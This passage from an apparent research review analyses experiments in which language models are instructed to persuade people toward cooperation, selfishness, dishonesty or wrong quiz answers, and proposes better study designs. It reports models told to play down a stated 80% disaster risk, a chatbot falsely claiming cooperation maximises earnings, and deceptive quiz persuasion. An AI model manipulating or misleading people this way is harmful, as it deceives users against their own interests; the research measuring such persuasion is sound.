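| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with data to a person without data, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. Dividing GPT-4's odds with data by its odds without data gives the effect of the data on GPT-4, an increase of 48.7% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487).

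Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* published in September 2026, they attributed that result to a calculation error and gave a corrected p-value of 0.07, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive. Møller and colleagues could not have taken the correction into account because their paper appeared about three months earlier.

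Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used personal data more effectively than people did, which is a claim about an interaction. Access to the data multiplied the odds of persuasion by 1.487 for GPT-4 and by 0.843 for human opponents, a ratio of 1.76. A rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 1.0 to 3.1, so the result is borderline significant. I calculated this interval from the published ones, assuming that the two comparisons are independent. Human opponents also had little time to read a profile and work it into an argument.

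There is no good evidence that strong opinions on a topic weakened the effect. On topics with strong opinions, GPT-4 with data raised the odds by 64.2% relative to a human without data, which was not significant (interval −14.7% to +216.1%). However, each topic group contained only a third of the debates, and the interval easily includes the overall figure of 81.2%.

A mismatched profile would have been useful in this experiment too, because the prompt that gave GPT-4 personal data also told it to "astutely use this information" to persuade its opponent. That extra instruction might have made GPT-4 more persuasive even with the wrong profile. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without the data. They suspect that the data changed which issues it raised.

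### Small effects in political conversations

Much larger experiments suggest that personalisation usually adds little. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on conversations about political issues between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

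Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the models in three ways:

- They added the participant's starting opinion and her written explanation of it to the prompt.
- They trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine demographic and political facts about each person.
- They had a second model use all of this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

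Without personalisation, the models moved opinions by 8.5 points relative to the control group. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of that effect, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

These results don't contradict the corrected result from the debate experiment, whose interval includes both a small benefit and a very large one. The two projects also differed in what information the model had, what people did and what the researchers measured.

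| Experiment | Information added | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | SVO class and matching arguments | Chat about a pledge in each of five rounds | Tokens given |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Read six short posts | Share of ten cents |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Argue an assigned side | Agreement from 1 to 5 |
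| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Discuss a political issue | Agreement from 0 to 100 |

The simplest method that Hackenburg and colleagues used gave the model information it could have obtained by asking. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so a generic model had time to find out what a participant believed and why. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had less opportunity to learn about its opponent. A ready-made profile may therefore help more in a short conversation, but neither team varied conversation length to test this.

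The outcome matters because reporting a new opinion is free, while each extra token in the collective-risk game costs a player five cents. SVO may also be more relevant to how much a player contributes than age or ethnicity is to a debate about school uniforms, one of the topics Salvi and colleagues used. The small effect of personalisation in political conversations is a reason to expect a small effect in a cooperation game, but it isn't proof of one.

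Hackenburg and colleagues also found that some strategies based on psychological theory made the models less persuasive. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to reflect on their own experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

If the SVO strategies that Møller and colleagues wrote for their models kept the models from using better arguments, that harm could have cancelled out any benefit from knowing a player's class. An experiment that adds the class and the strategies together would then show little or no benefit.

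### SVO as a moderator

Møller and colleagues found that the personalised cooperative model had a clear effect on individualistic players but not on cooperative ones. A larger experiment could confirm that players' orientation is a moderator, meaning a characteristic associated with a larger or smaller treatment effect. Even then, it would not show that their orientation caused the difference in response.

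Researchers can measure SVO but not assign it, so other differences between the classes, such as income or understanding of the game, could explain the result. An analyst can adjust for age, gender, education and trust, which Møller and colleagues recorded, but not for differences they didn't measure. Cooperative players may also have planned to give more from the start, which would leave the model less room to raise their contributions.

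The arguments themselves are another possible cause, since the model was instructed to appeal to duty with cooperative players and to insurance with individualistic ones. If the insurance argument is more persuasive to everyone, individualistic players would respond more because they were the ones who heard it.

Researchers can test this by choosing the argument at random within each class, so that half the cooperative players and half the individualistic players hear each one. Suppose the average contributions, in invented numbers, are these:

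| Average contribution (tokens) | Duty argument | Insurance argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative players | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Individualistic players | 5.9 | 6.3 |

The benefit of fit is the average advantage of the argument meant for a player's own class:

fit = ½ × [(6.4 − 6.8) + (6.3 − 5.9)] = 0.

Here the insurance argument adds 0.4 tokens in both classes, so matching arguments to players has no benefit. But suppose a generic model uses the duty argument with everyone, while a personalised model uses duty with cooperative players and insurance with individualistic ones. Personalisation would then raise individualistic players' contributions by 0.4 tokens and leave cooperative players' contributions unchanged. This closely resembles the published result, even though neither argument suits one class better than the other.

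Comparing matched profiles with reversed ones can mislead in the same way when the classes differ in size. With these numbers and 70% individualistic players, the matched group would average 6.33 tokens and the mismatched group 6.17, only because more players in the matched group hear the better argument. Assigning each argument to half of each class prevents this.

Randomising the argument still would not establish that SVO itself is the reason an argument works. The insurance argument might work better than the duty argument for individualistic players only because they tend to worry more about money. In that case, an assistant's designer could still use the SVO test to choose the argument, since the test would identify the right people. A psychologist who wanted to know why the argument worked would also need to measure worry about money.

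Testing fit would take fewer players if researchers assigned arguments to individual players instead of whole groups and looked only at the first round. Players make their first contribution before they learn anything about the others' choices, so each player can count as a separate observation. Assuming individual contributions have a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens, researchers would need about 545 players in each of the four cells for 80% power to detect a fit of 0.3 tokens. The total of about 2,200 is 70% more than Møller and colleagues had in their whole experiment. The calculation also assumes equal numbers of cooperative and individualistic players, which researchers could arrange by giving people the SVO test before inviting them to the game.

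## Can persuasion toward cooperation be compared with persuasion toward selfishness?

Møller and colleagues report that their two selfish models lowered contributions by an average of 0.79 tokens relative to the control, while their two cooperative models raised them by only 0.30. The models did not face equally hard tasks, so this difference does not show that people are easier to talk into selfishness than into cooperation.

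The researchers compared each arm with the control but did not test whether the selfish effect was larger than the cooperative one. The difference between the two effects is

(control − selfish average) − (cooperative average − control) = 0.49 tokens.

The control average appears twice in this formula, so any error in it counts double. If contributions have a standard deviation of 1.5 tokens between games, as assumed earlier, the difference has a standard error of about 0.47 and could easily be due to chance. It would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.8 tokens. This calculation and those below are arithmetic on published figures, not new estimates of how persuasive the models were.

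### The size of the request

The cooperative model's request was typically one token more than the player had pledged, and the selfish model's was two or three fewer. The next table divides each model's effect by the size of the requested change.

| Model | Effect (tokens) | Typical request (tokens) | Effect per token requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, generic | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Cooperative, personalised | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
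| Selfish, generic | 0.68 | 2 to 3 | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| Selfish, personalised | 0.89 | 2 to 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 |

By this measure, cooperative and selfish persuasion were about equally strong. But the calculation assumes that a request three times as large has three times the effect. Players might reject a large request, in which case the selfish model could have achieved more by asking for less. The models also chose their requests after reading each player's pledge and replies, so comparing players who received small and large requests would not isolate the effect of request size. Researchers would need to assign the size at random.

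Neither prompt specified an amount, so the models may have relied on the rest of their instructions, which gave 6 tokens as the equal share. A cooperative model talking to someone who had pledged 6 had no obvious higher target, whereas a selfish model instructed to maximise the player's earnings could aim for zero.

Whether unequal requests are a flaw depends on the purpose of the study. A regulator who wants to know the effect of instructing a model to make people selfish should include the model's tendency to ask for a lot, because it is part of the danger. A psychologist who wants to know whether people accept selfish arguments more readily has to keep the cooperative and selfish requests the same size. Møller and colleagues' worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench is closer to the psychologist's question.

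### Differences between the prompts

The selfish prompt also instructed the model to play down the risk of disaster, an objective with no cooperative counterpart. A true mirror image would have told the cooperative model to play up the risk. The generic cooperative model had no instruction about how to present the risk. The personalised model was instructed only to present a contribution to individualistic players as insurance against losing everything.

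This difference affected honesty as well as emphasis. The researchers had told players that the risk was 80%, so a model that made it sound small was misleading them. The cooperative prompt didn't ask for anything similar. Comparing the two directions therefore mixes the effect of arguing for selfishness with the effect of being willing to mislead.

The strategies for cooperative players differed too. The selfish model was supposed to make these players doubt that others would contribute, while the cooperative model was supposed to appeal to duty, fairness and guilt. Such doubts can lead even a purely selfish player to give less, so the selfish model had an argument that could work on anyone. A matching cooperative strategy would have reassured players that others were likely to contribute.

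The background contained the mistaken claim that disaster was certain. A cooperative model could have repeated this claim, which might have frightened players into giving more. But the background also illustrated the payment rule with a player who gives all 10 tokens and earns nothing, and another who gives 1 and keeps 9. It had no example of a group that succeeds by giving 6 each. The published results don't show which of these details mattered.

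*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) shows how to give advisers more equal instructions. In its experiment, 51 people each wrote two short texts in random order, one recommending a selfish option and one a prosocial option. The selfish option gave the decision-maker 100 points and a climate charity nothing, while the prosocial one split the points 60 to 40. Advisers could earn the same £2 bonus for successful advice of either kind, and GPT-4 received comparable instructions. Only 60 people then chose between the options, and the researchers collected their choices to study punishment, so the experiment does not show which kind of advice was more persuasive.

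### Room to move

Control groups in the collective-risk game met 3.75 of 5 thresholds on average, so a cooperative model could raise that average by at most 1.25 and a selfish model could lower it by at most 3.75. Control players gave 6.30 of their 10 tokens, so contributions could rise by at most 3.70 tokens or fall by at most 6.30. The table shows each effect as a share of the largest possible change in that direction.

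| Model | Change in thresholds met | Share of room | Change in contributions | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, generic | +0.54 | 43% | +0.32 | 9% |
| Cooperative, personalised | +0.45 | 36% | +0.27 | 7% |
| Selfish, generic | −1.21 | 32% | −0.68 | 11% |
| Selfish, personalised | −1.71 | 46% | −0.89 | 14% |

When effects are measured as a share of the room available to move, the asymmetry disappears for thresholds, where the average effect is about 40% in one direction and 39% in the other. Some asymmetry remains for contributions, where the selfish effect is about 1.6 times the cooperative one by this measure, compared with 2.7 times in tokens.

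The remaining difference depends on how much players could realistically give. Control players already gave more than the equal share of 6 tokens, and a player who expects her group to succeed has no reason to give more, however generous she is. In this game, no player gives more than 8 tokens in a successful equilibrium. If the practical limit is 8 instead of 10, the cooperative models achieved 16% to 19% of the possible increase in contributions, a larger share than the selfish models achieved of the possible decrease.

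Odds of success are another way, besides shares of room, to compare effects that start from an uneven baseline. The odds are the number of rounds won for each round lost, which was three in the control groups. The cooperative models multiplied those odds by 2.0 (generic) and 1.75 (personalised), while the selfish models divided them by 2.9 and 4.4. The selfish models still had the larger effect on this scale.

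There is no purely statistical reason to prefer one of these scales. They rank the two effects differently because the control success rate is 75%. If it had been 50%, it could have risen or fallen by the same amount, and all the scales would have shown the same effect as larger.

The threshold can also make equal persuasion look unequal. Suppose eight groups contribute 27, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 and 36 tokens. These invented totals have the same average and success rate as the control arm. If every group gives 2 tokens more, one additional group reaches the threshold of 30. If every group gives 2 tokens less, two additional groups fail. The change in the number of successful groups is twice as large in the second case, even though contributions changed by the same amount.

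### Selfish advice and the player's own interest

The models instructed to encourage selfishness reduced players' earnings. Players who talked to the generic model earned an average of 14 cents less than control players, and those who talked to the personalised model earned 19 cents less, a loss of 28%. The personalised group kept an extra 0.89 tokens per round, which would have been worth 22 cents over the game if no flood had come, but the additional failures cost them more than that.

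The cooperative models brought only a small financial benefit. Groups with the generic cooperative model met about half a threshold more on average than control groups, but their members earned only 4 cents more. Each player contributed an extra 0.32 tokens per round, or 8 cents over the game, which offset much of the gain from avoiding floods.

Differences in payoffs complicate comparisons between experiments. Selfish advice is financially correct in a prisoners' dilemma, so if selfish persuasion proves stronger there, it may be because the advice is right. That explanation works less well in the collective-risk game, where following selfish advice usually left everyone in the group worse off.

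### A prisoners' dilemma with two chatbots

The best evidence for an asymmetry comes from an experiment in which the two requests were equal in size. Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), in *AI Advice and Cooperation*, had 500 Americans play one round of a prisoners' dilemma with another person. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1.

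About 100 participants chose without advice. The other 400 had four minutes to talk to GPT-4o, which had instructions to promote either cooperation or defection. The researchers told half of these participants which choice their own chatbot and their partner's chatbot promoted. The rest knew only that their partner had access to the same chatbot.

A player with two options can only switch or stay, so neither chatbot could recommend a bigger change than the other. They were also about equally consistent, with the cooperative chatbot recommending cooperation to 85% of participants who asked about the game and the opposing one recommending defection to 81%.

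Aharon and colleagues published regression coefficients, from which the following cooperation rates are calculated.

| Condition | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 79% |
| Cooperative chatbot, aim not disclosed | 79% |
| Cooperative chatbot, aim disclosed | 90% |
| Opposing chatbot, aim not disclosed | 54% |
| Opposing chatbot, aim disclosed | 26% |

Limited room for change doesn't fully explain the difference. The opposing chatbot's effect was also larger in the regression, which uses the logarithm of the odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit. Based on the published standard errors, the gap between the two effects is about 2.0 standard errors from zero without disclosure and 2.4 with it.

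The experiment still had no neutral chat. If simply discussing the game with a chatbot for four minutes lowered cooperation from 79% to about 67%, the two chatbots would have been about equally persuasive when their aims were hidden. The payoffs are another possible explanation, because the opposing chatbot could truthfully say that defection paid more whatever the partner did. In one conversation, the cooperative chatbot falsely told a participant that cooperating would maximise her earnings.

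Disclosing the chatbots' aims widened the gap between the two chatbots from 25 percentage points to 64, although Aharon and colleagues had predicted that people who knew a chatbot's aim would ignore its advice. The gap probably grew because the disclosure also told players what their partners were hearing. A player who knows her partner has just talked to a chatbot that promotes defection has good reason to expect defection, and may defect to protect herself. Her beliefs about her partner would then have changed her choice without the chatbot persuading her of anything. To measure the effect of disclosure alone, researchers would need to tell each player about her own chatbot but not her partner's.

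### Advice about honesty

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in an experiment on lying. In the experiment, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. They earned 50 pence for each point they reported, and nobody could check their reports. Some participants first read a short text encouraging honesty or dishonesty, written by either a person or GPT-J, an open-source language model.

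The researchers made the two kinds of advice more comparable than the prompts in the collective-risk experiment were. Human advisers followed the same writing rules and could earn the same £3 bonus whichever behaviour they promoted. The researchers then trained GPT-J on examples of each kind and put all the texts through the same quality checks.

Participants reported an average of 3.98 without advice, 4.00 after honest advice from the model, and 4.59 after dishonest advice from the model. Human advice had almost the same effects. Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no difference. Those who knew that their dishonest advice came from an AI reported an average of 4.61.

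Leib and colleagues conclude that dishonest advice corrupts people while honest advice does not make them more honest. But an honest group would average 3.5, so honest advice could lower the average by only 0.48, while dishonest advice could raise it by 2.02. Dishonest advice produced 30% of its maximum possible rise. If honest advice had produced 30% of its maximum possible fall, the average would have dropped by about 0.15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of honest advice runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31, so the experiment can't rule out that honest advice was proportionally as effective as dishonest advice.

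An earlier experiment makes that explanation less likely. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports the same kind of test with GPT-2, an older model. Participants reported an average of 4.22 without advice, 4.99 after dishonest advice and 4.22 after honest advice. Honest advice could have lowered the average by 0.72 points, but it again produced no change. Two null results are better evidence of a real asymmetry than one, although participants in both experiments had a financial reason to follow dishonest advice.

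### True and false answers to a quiz

A third kind of experiment suggests the opposite. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person paid to persuade them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

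People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. The 2.9-point difference between Claude's two effects is similar to their standard errors (2.0 and 2.6), so it is weak evidence that Claude is more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers.

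The researchers also compared the effects without the 12 easiest questions, which more than 90% of the solo participants had answered correctly. Such a high score leaves a truthful persuader little room to raise it and a deceptive one much more room to lower it. Removing these questions lowered the starting point enough to reverse the asymmetry, with truthful persuasion raising scores by 15.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowering them by 10.9.

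The next table puts these experiments side by side. Each effect is followed by its share of the room available in that direction.

| Experiment | Without a persuader | Toward cooperation, honesty or truth | Away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma, aim not disclosed | 79% cooperated | 0 points (0%) | 25 points (32%) |
| Prisoners' dilemma, aim disclosed | 79% cooperated | 11 points (52%) | 53 points (67%) |
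| Die rolls, GPT-J's advice | 3.98 reported | None (0%) | 0.61 (30%) |
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% correct | 12.2 points (41%) | 15.1 points (22%) |
| Quiz, DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% correct | 8.3 points (34%) | 17.5 points (23%) |

The last row comes from a follow-up study with another model and a partly different set of questions. In that study, deception changed more answers, but truthful persuasion again achieved a larger share of its maximum possible effect.

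In the quiz, correct answers earned participants money, so truthful persuasion served their financial interest and deceptive persuasion harmed it. In the other two experiments, the prisoners' dilemma and the die-rolling task, selfish or dishonest behaviour paid more. The persuader who argued for the more profitable choice had the larger effect, as a share of room, in all five rows of the table. Financial interest could therefore explain the whole pattern, even if people have no special weakness for bad advice. This is still a hypothesis to test, because the experiments also differ in many other ways.

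Liu and colleagues randomised the direction of persuasion within each participant, so deceptive persuasion on one question could weaken truthful persuasion on the next. When participants stayed confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, the share of its later suggestions they accepted fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Møller and colleagues avoided this problem by persuading each group in only one direction.

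### Excuses and reputations

Apart from money, people might accept selfish advice readily because it gives them an excuse to contribute less when they are already tempted to. Møller and colleagues call their selfish messages "exculpatory" for this reason. Cooperative advice gives most players little new information, because they already know the moral case for contributing.

The punishment study by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra shows that people can also judge a selfish choice less harshly when it followed selfish advice. The study's 633 evaluators could pay to reduce the earnings of people who had chosen the selfish option. They spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had received no advice, 4.34 on those who had received selfish advice, and 6.12 on those who had ignored prosocial advice.

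In *The asymmetric effect of narratives on prosocial behavior*, Hillenbrand and Verrina (2022) gave people stories in favour of a prosocial or a selfish action, in a series of experiments with more than 1,500 participants. Both kinds of story changed how people saw the action. The prosocial stories made behaviour more prosocial, but the stories favouring selfishness did not make it more selfish on average and may have made it slightly less so. Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that stories favouring selfishness can make people more careful about their reputation, because following one would make them look easily influenced.

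The collective-risk game showed the opposite asymmetry. Reputation might explain some of the difference, because players in that game saw only their group's total and could not tell who had given less. An excuse could still have helped a player justify a low contribution to herself. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same selfish chat with individual contributions hidden in some groups and visible in others.

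### When cooperative messages backfire

Researchers sometimes find selfish effects that they did not set out to produce. Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*, studied 265 people in a collective-risk game about a pest spreading between farms. In most arms, a cartoon assistant called Pat the Bot commented on the game after some rounds. Pat displayed fixed sentences, with the group's averages filled in where needed, and did not use a language model. Each participant's four fellow players were also computer programs.

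The researchers expected every kind of comment to raise contributions. Some comments explained the shared problem, for example that a larger fund made the pest less likely to spread. Others described the consequences of players' choices, including the effect on their own bonus. Players received 5 coins per round and could give as many as they had.

| Comments | Average contribution after a comment (coins) |
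|---|---|
| None | 3.22 |
| The shared problem | 3.62 |
| Consequences of players' choices | 3.13 |
| Both | 3.37 |

Only comments about the shared problem clearly raised contributions above the control, and this result is less certain than it looks. The published test statistic is too large for a test that used one average per player, so the test must have counted each player's rounds as separate observations. The amount players had left at the end of the game did not differ significantly between the arms (p = 0.126).

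Renoux and colleagues suggest that comments about consequences may have reminded players of their own earnings and made them slightly more selfish. The evidence is weak, because players in that arm gave only 0.09 coins less than players in the control arm. Still, a model arguing for cooperation could have the same problem if it explains that contributing protects a player's bonus, because this also draws her attention to the bonus. A study that compares the two directions of persuasion should therefore define them by the model's instructions and check the conversations to see what the model emphasised.

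### A fairer comparison

To compare the two directions fairly, researchers would first need to control the size of the request. They could randomly assign each model to ask players to change their pledges by one or two tokens in its direction, and check the transcripts to see whether it did. Players whose first pledge was below 2 or above 8 could not make the larger change in both directions, so the main comparison should leave them out. This design would also show whether asking for twice as much has twice the effect.

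The two prompts should contain the same number of objectives, and each objective should be the exact reverse of its counterpart. If one model may cast doubt on what other players will give, the other should be allowed to offer reassurance about it. Both should have to describe the risk accurately. A separate experiment could allow both to mislead, which would measure how much deception adds to persuasion in each direction.

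Even when the prompts are perfectly matched, one side has the better financial argument. Researchers could lower the risk of disaster from 80% to 60% to remove that advantage for a player who expects the others to give 24 tokens, because she would then earn 4 on average whether she gave 6 or nothing. Neither model could truthfully tell her that following its advice would earn her more.

The baseline should be near the middle, with control players giving about half their tokens and about half the groups reaching the threshold. Researchers should set it with a pilot study, because earlier results are an unreliable guide. Aharon and colleagues used payoffs that had produced 50.6% cooperation in previous research, but 79% of their own control group cooperated. The control should include a neutral chat, so that the effects of discussing the game are not mistaken for the effects of persuasion in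 one direction.

Running a linear public-goods game alongside the threshold game would help separate the effects of persuasion from those of the rules. In the four-player linear game described earlier, each token given adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings, so giving one token more or one fewer changes the total by the same amount. There is no threshold that a small drop in giving could cause the group to miss. A single round without feedback would also let researchers treat each player as a separate observation.

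The control average counts twice in the comparison, so about half the players should be in the neutral arm and a quarter in each persuasive arm. An experiment of this kind would need about 3,300 players for 80% power to detect an asymmetry of 0.49 tokens, assuming individual contributions have a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens. The repeated threshold game would need about 1,180 groups, or 5,900 players, if the standard deviation between groups is 1.5 tokens.

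Selfish advice is financially sound in the linear game, so if selfish persuasion had a stronger effect there, the financial incentive could explain it. If the difference disappeared in the threshold game with a 60% risk, the incentive would probably be the reason for it. If selfish persuasion still changed contributions more when neither choice paid better, with equal requests and matched prompts, that would be much better evidence that people are easier to persuade toward selfishness.

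## What changes when the persuaded people play in groups over several rounds?

If a model talks one player into giving less, the other four players see a smaller total at the end of the round. Some of them may then give less in the next round, although nobody has persuaded them. A treatment's effect on the person who receives it is called a direct effect, and its effect on the people around her is called a spillover. Vaccine researchers also have to account for spillovers, because vaccinating one person also protects her neighbours. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that causal inference generally assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that this assumption is usually false for infectious diseases.

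In most repeated group games, a player's contribution can depend on the other players' conversations with the model as well as her own. Møller and colleagues gave all the players in a group the same treatment and showed them the group's total after every round. By the time a player makes her final choice in round four, she has had four conversations with the model and seen three totals, which the other players' twelve earlier conversations may have influenced. Her contribution in that round reflects both the model's attempts to persuade her and her reaction to the group's results.

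The first round gives the best measure of the direct effect of the AI's advice on a player. Players haven't seen any results yet, so any difference from the control group comes from the advice each player received. The exception is when players know that the rest of the group is also getting advice from an AI, because that knowledge alone could change how much they give.

### Knowing that others may use AI

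Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this exception in a preregistered experiment with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. Participants played one round of the four-player linear game described earlier, with 20 tokens each. In one arm, nobody could use AI and everyone knew it. In another, participants could not use AI but were told that some members of their group might. A third arm allowed participants to use AI, which made that statement true.

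| Average, in tokens | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 | 0.042 |
| What participants expected others to give | 7.79 | 7.28 | 0.398 |
| What participants thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 | <0.001 |

Contributions were 22% lower when others might use AI. (Atella-Suri and Kube report 29% because they divide the difference by the lower average.) The clearest change in beliefs was about the norm. Participants thought others would consider a smaller contribution acceptable, but they did not expect others to contribute significantly less.

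The evidence that contributions fell is weaker than it appears from the p-value, because the researchers used one-sided tests for their preregistered predictions. A two-sided 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from a fall of 4.4 tokens to a rise of about 0.15.

The same participants then played a weakest-link game, in which the return on everyone's effort depends on the lowest effort in the group. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI would help by showing players that they all earn the most when everyone makes a high effort. But average effort fell from 12.62 to 10.40 out of 20 when other players might use AI. This result may be more relevant to a collective-risk game, where a player's contribution is also wasted if the others contribute too little.

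Participants had reason to be unsure what an AI would recommend. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models 100 times each what to do in the linear game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times.

Other evidence is mixed on whether the mere possibility of AI use affects cooperation. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants in a prisoners' dilemma cooperated 49% of the time when an AI made the other player's decision and 57% when a person did. However, Atella-Suri and Kube cite work by Dvorak and colleagues in which cooperation fell when participants knew AI was making the decision, but not when they were unsure.

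Møller and colleagues don't report whether players knew that the others in their group were also talking to a model. If they knew and gave less because of it, the cooperative model would look less effective than it was and the selfish model more effective, even in the first round. Comparisons between the four AI arms would be more reliable, since players in all of them would have had the same knowledge.

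### Why cooperation might fade and selfishness persist

Møller and colleagues conclude that the effect of cooperative persuasion wears off while that of selfish persuasion lasts. Players may soon have tired of appeals to cooperate but still found selfish advice convincing. The rules of the game could also produce this pattern, even if both models remained equally persuasive in every round.

At the control arm's average contribution of 6.30 tokens, a group of five would give 31.5 tokens, just above the threshold of 30. With the generic cooperative model, the total would be 33.1. If a player in such a group gave 7 tokens, saw a total of 33, and expected the others to give 26 again, her best reply would be to give only 4. The surplus created by cooperative persuasion therefore gives players a reason to contribute less in the next round.

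With the personalised selfish model, the equivalent total is about 27. A player who gave 5 of those tokens knows that the others gave 22. If she expects them to give 22 again, filling the gap earns her no more on average than giving nothing. If she expects even one token less, giving nothing is better. Conditional cooperators may also give less. Atella-Suri and Kube classed 73% to 80% of the participants in their two main arms as conditional cooperators.

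A simple model shows how much these reactions could matter. Let g be the difference from the control in the average contribution, p the effect of each round's conversation, and k the strength of players' reaction to the previous round:

cooperative arm: g in this round = p − k × (g in the last round)

selfish arm: g in this round = −p + k × (g in the last round)

The minus sign before k in the cooperative arm means that players respond to a surplus by giving less. In the selfish arm, they respond to a shortfall by giving even less. The next table uses invented values of 0.5 tokens for p and 0.5 for k.

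| Difference from the control (tokens) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative arm | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Selfish arm | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −0.81 |

Both models change contributions by half a token in every round, yet by the end the selfish effect is nearly three times the cooperative one. The average effects are close to the published 0.30 and −0.79, but many other combinations of persuasion and reaction would fit those two numbers equally well.

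The effect can last even if the selfish model stops persuading people after the first round. If the model lowered contributions by 0.8 tokens in that round and had no further effect, then with a k of 0.9, contributions would still be 0.52 tokens below the control in round five.

There are two reasons not to attribute the whole difference to these reactions. First, the selfish model already had the larger effect in the first round, before players had seen any results. Feedback cannot explain that early difference, though the size of the model's requests or how much players could cut their contributions could. Second, players may respond to a failure by giving more, especially if the group missed the threshold by only a token or two. Groups with a selfish model still met the threshold in at least two of the five rounds on average, so cooperation did not simply collapse after a failure.

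### Stopping or randomising the messages

The arm suggested earlier, with a chat only in the first round, would also show whether the selfish effect lasts without further persuasion. If contributions returned to the control level in later rounds, the effect probably persisted in the original experiment because the persuasion was repeated. If they stayed low, the first conversation had a lasting effect, but it would still be unclear whether players had changed their attitude or were reacting to a bad first result.

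To separate these explanations, researchers could hide the totals until the end of the game in half the groups. If a player keeps giving less without learning that her group failed, something other than the failure must be influencing her. The experiment would also need control groups with hidden totals, because uncertainty about the group's progress could change contributions without persuasion.

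Researchers could also hold the chat in randomly chosen rounds, selected separately for each group. Groups with and without a chat in round four, for example, would then have had the same mix of earlier successes and failures on average, so the difference between them would measure the effect of one more conversation at that point in the game.

Holding a conversation in round four would be a good test of whether cooperative persuasion fades. If the conversation still raised contributions by half a token, players would still be responding to persuasion, and their reactions to earlier surpluses would be hiding the effect. If it did not raise contributions, the persuasion itself would have stopped working. Players without a conversation would still need a second chance to decide.

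Assigning conversations round by round is less useful for explaining why an effect persists. Researchers could compare round-four contributions between groups that did and did not have a conversation in round three, but the difference would again combine lasting persuasion with reactions to the round-three total. They would still need to hide the totals from some groups to separate the two.

### Persuading part of a group

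When a model talks to everyone in a group, researchers can't tell how much of a later change in contributions is spillover from other players. To measure spillovers, they need groups in which the model talks to only some players. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) studies a two-stage method in which researchers randomly choose what share of each group to treat, then randomly choose which members to treat. Baird and colleagues credit Hudgens and Halloran (2008) with establishing that this method can identify both treatment and spillover effects.

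*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) gives an example with 18 people in six groups of three. The researchers treat two people in each of three randomly chosen groups and one person in each of the other three. They can then compare untreated people who have two treated group members with untreated people who have one.

The method assumes that people influence only members of their own group. This can be hard to guarantee in villages or schools, where people have friends in other groups, but it is reasonable for strangers in separate online games.

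In an example with invented numbers, a selfish model talks to none, two or all of the players in a five-player game. In a later round, players give an average of 6.3 tokens when the model talks to nobody. When it talks to two players, those two give an average of 5.6 and the other three give 6.0. When it talks to all five, they give an average of 5.4. Researchers can estimate four different effects from the groups with two persuaded players.

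| Effect when two of five players are persuaded | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: persuaded players against unpersuaded players in the same groups | 5.6 − 6.0 | −0.4 |
| Spillover on unpersuaded players | 6.0 − 6.3 | −0.3 |
| Total effect on persuaded players | 5.6 − 6.3 | −0.7 |
| Overall effect on everyone in the group | 5.84 − 6.3 | −0.46 |

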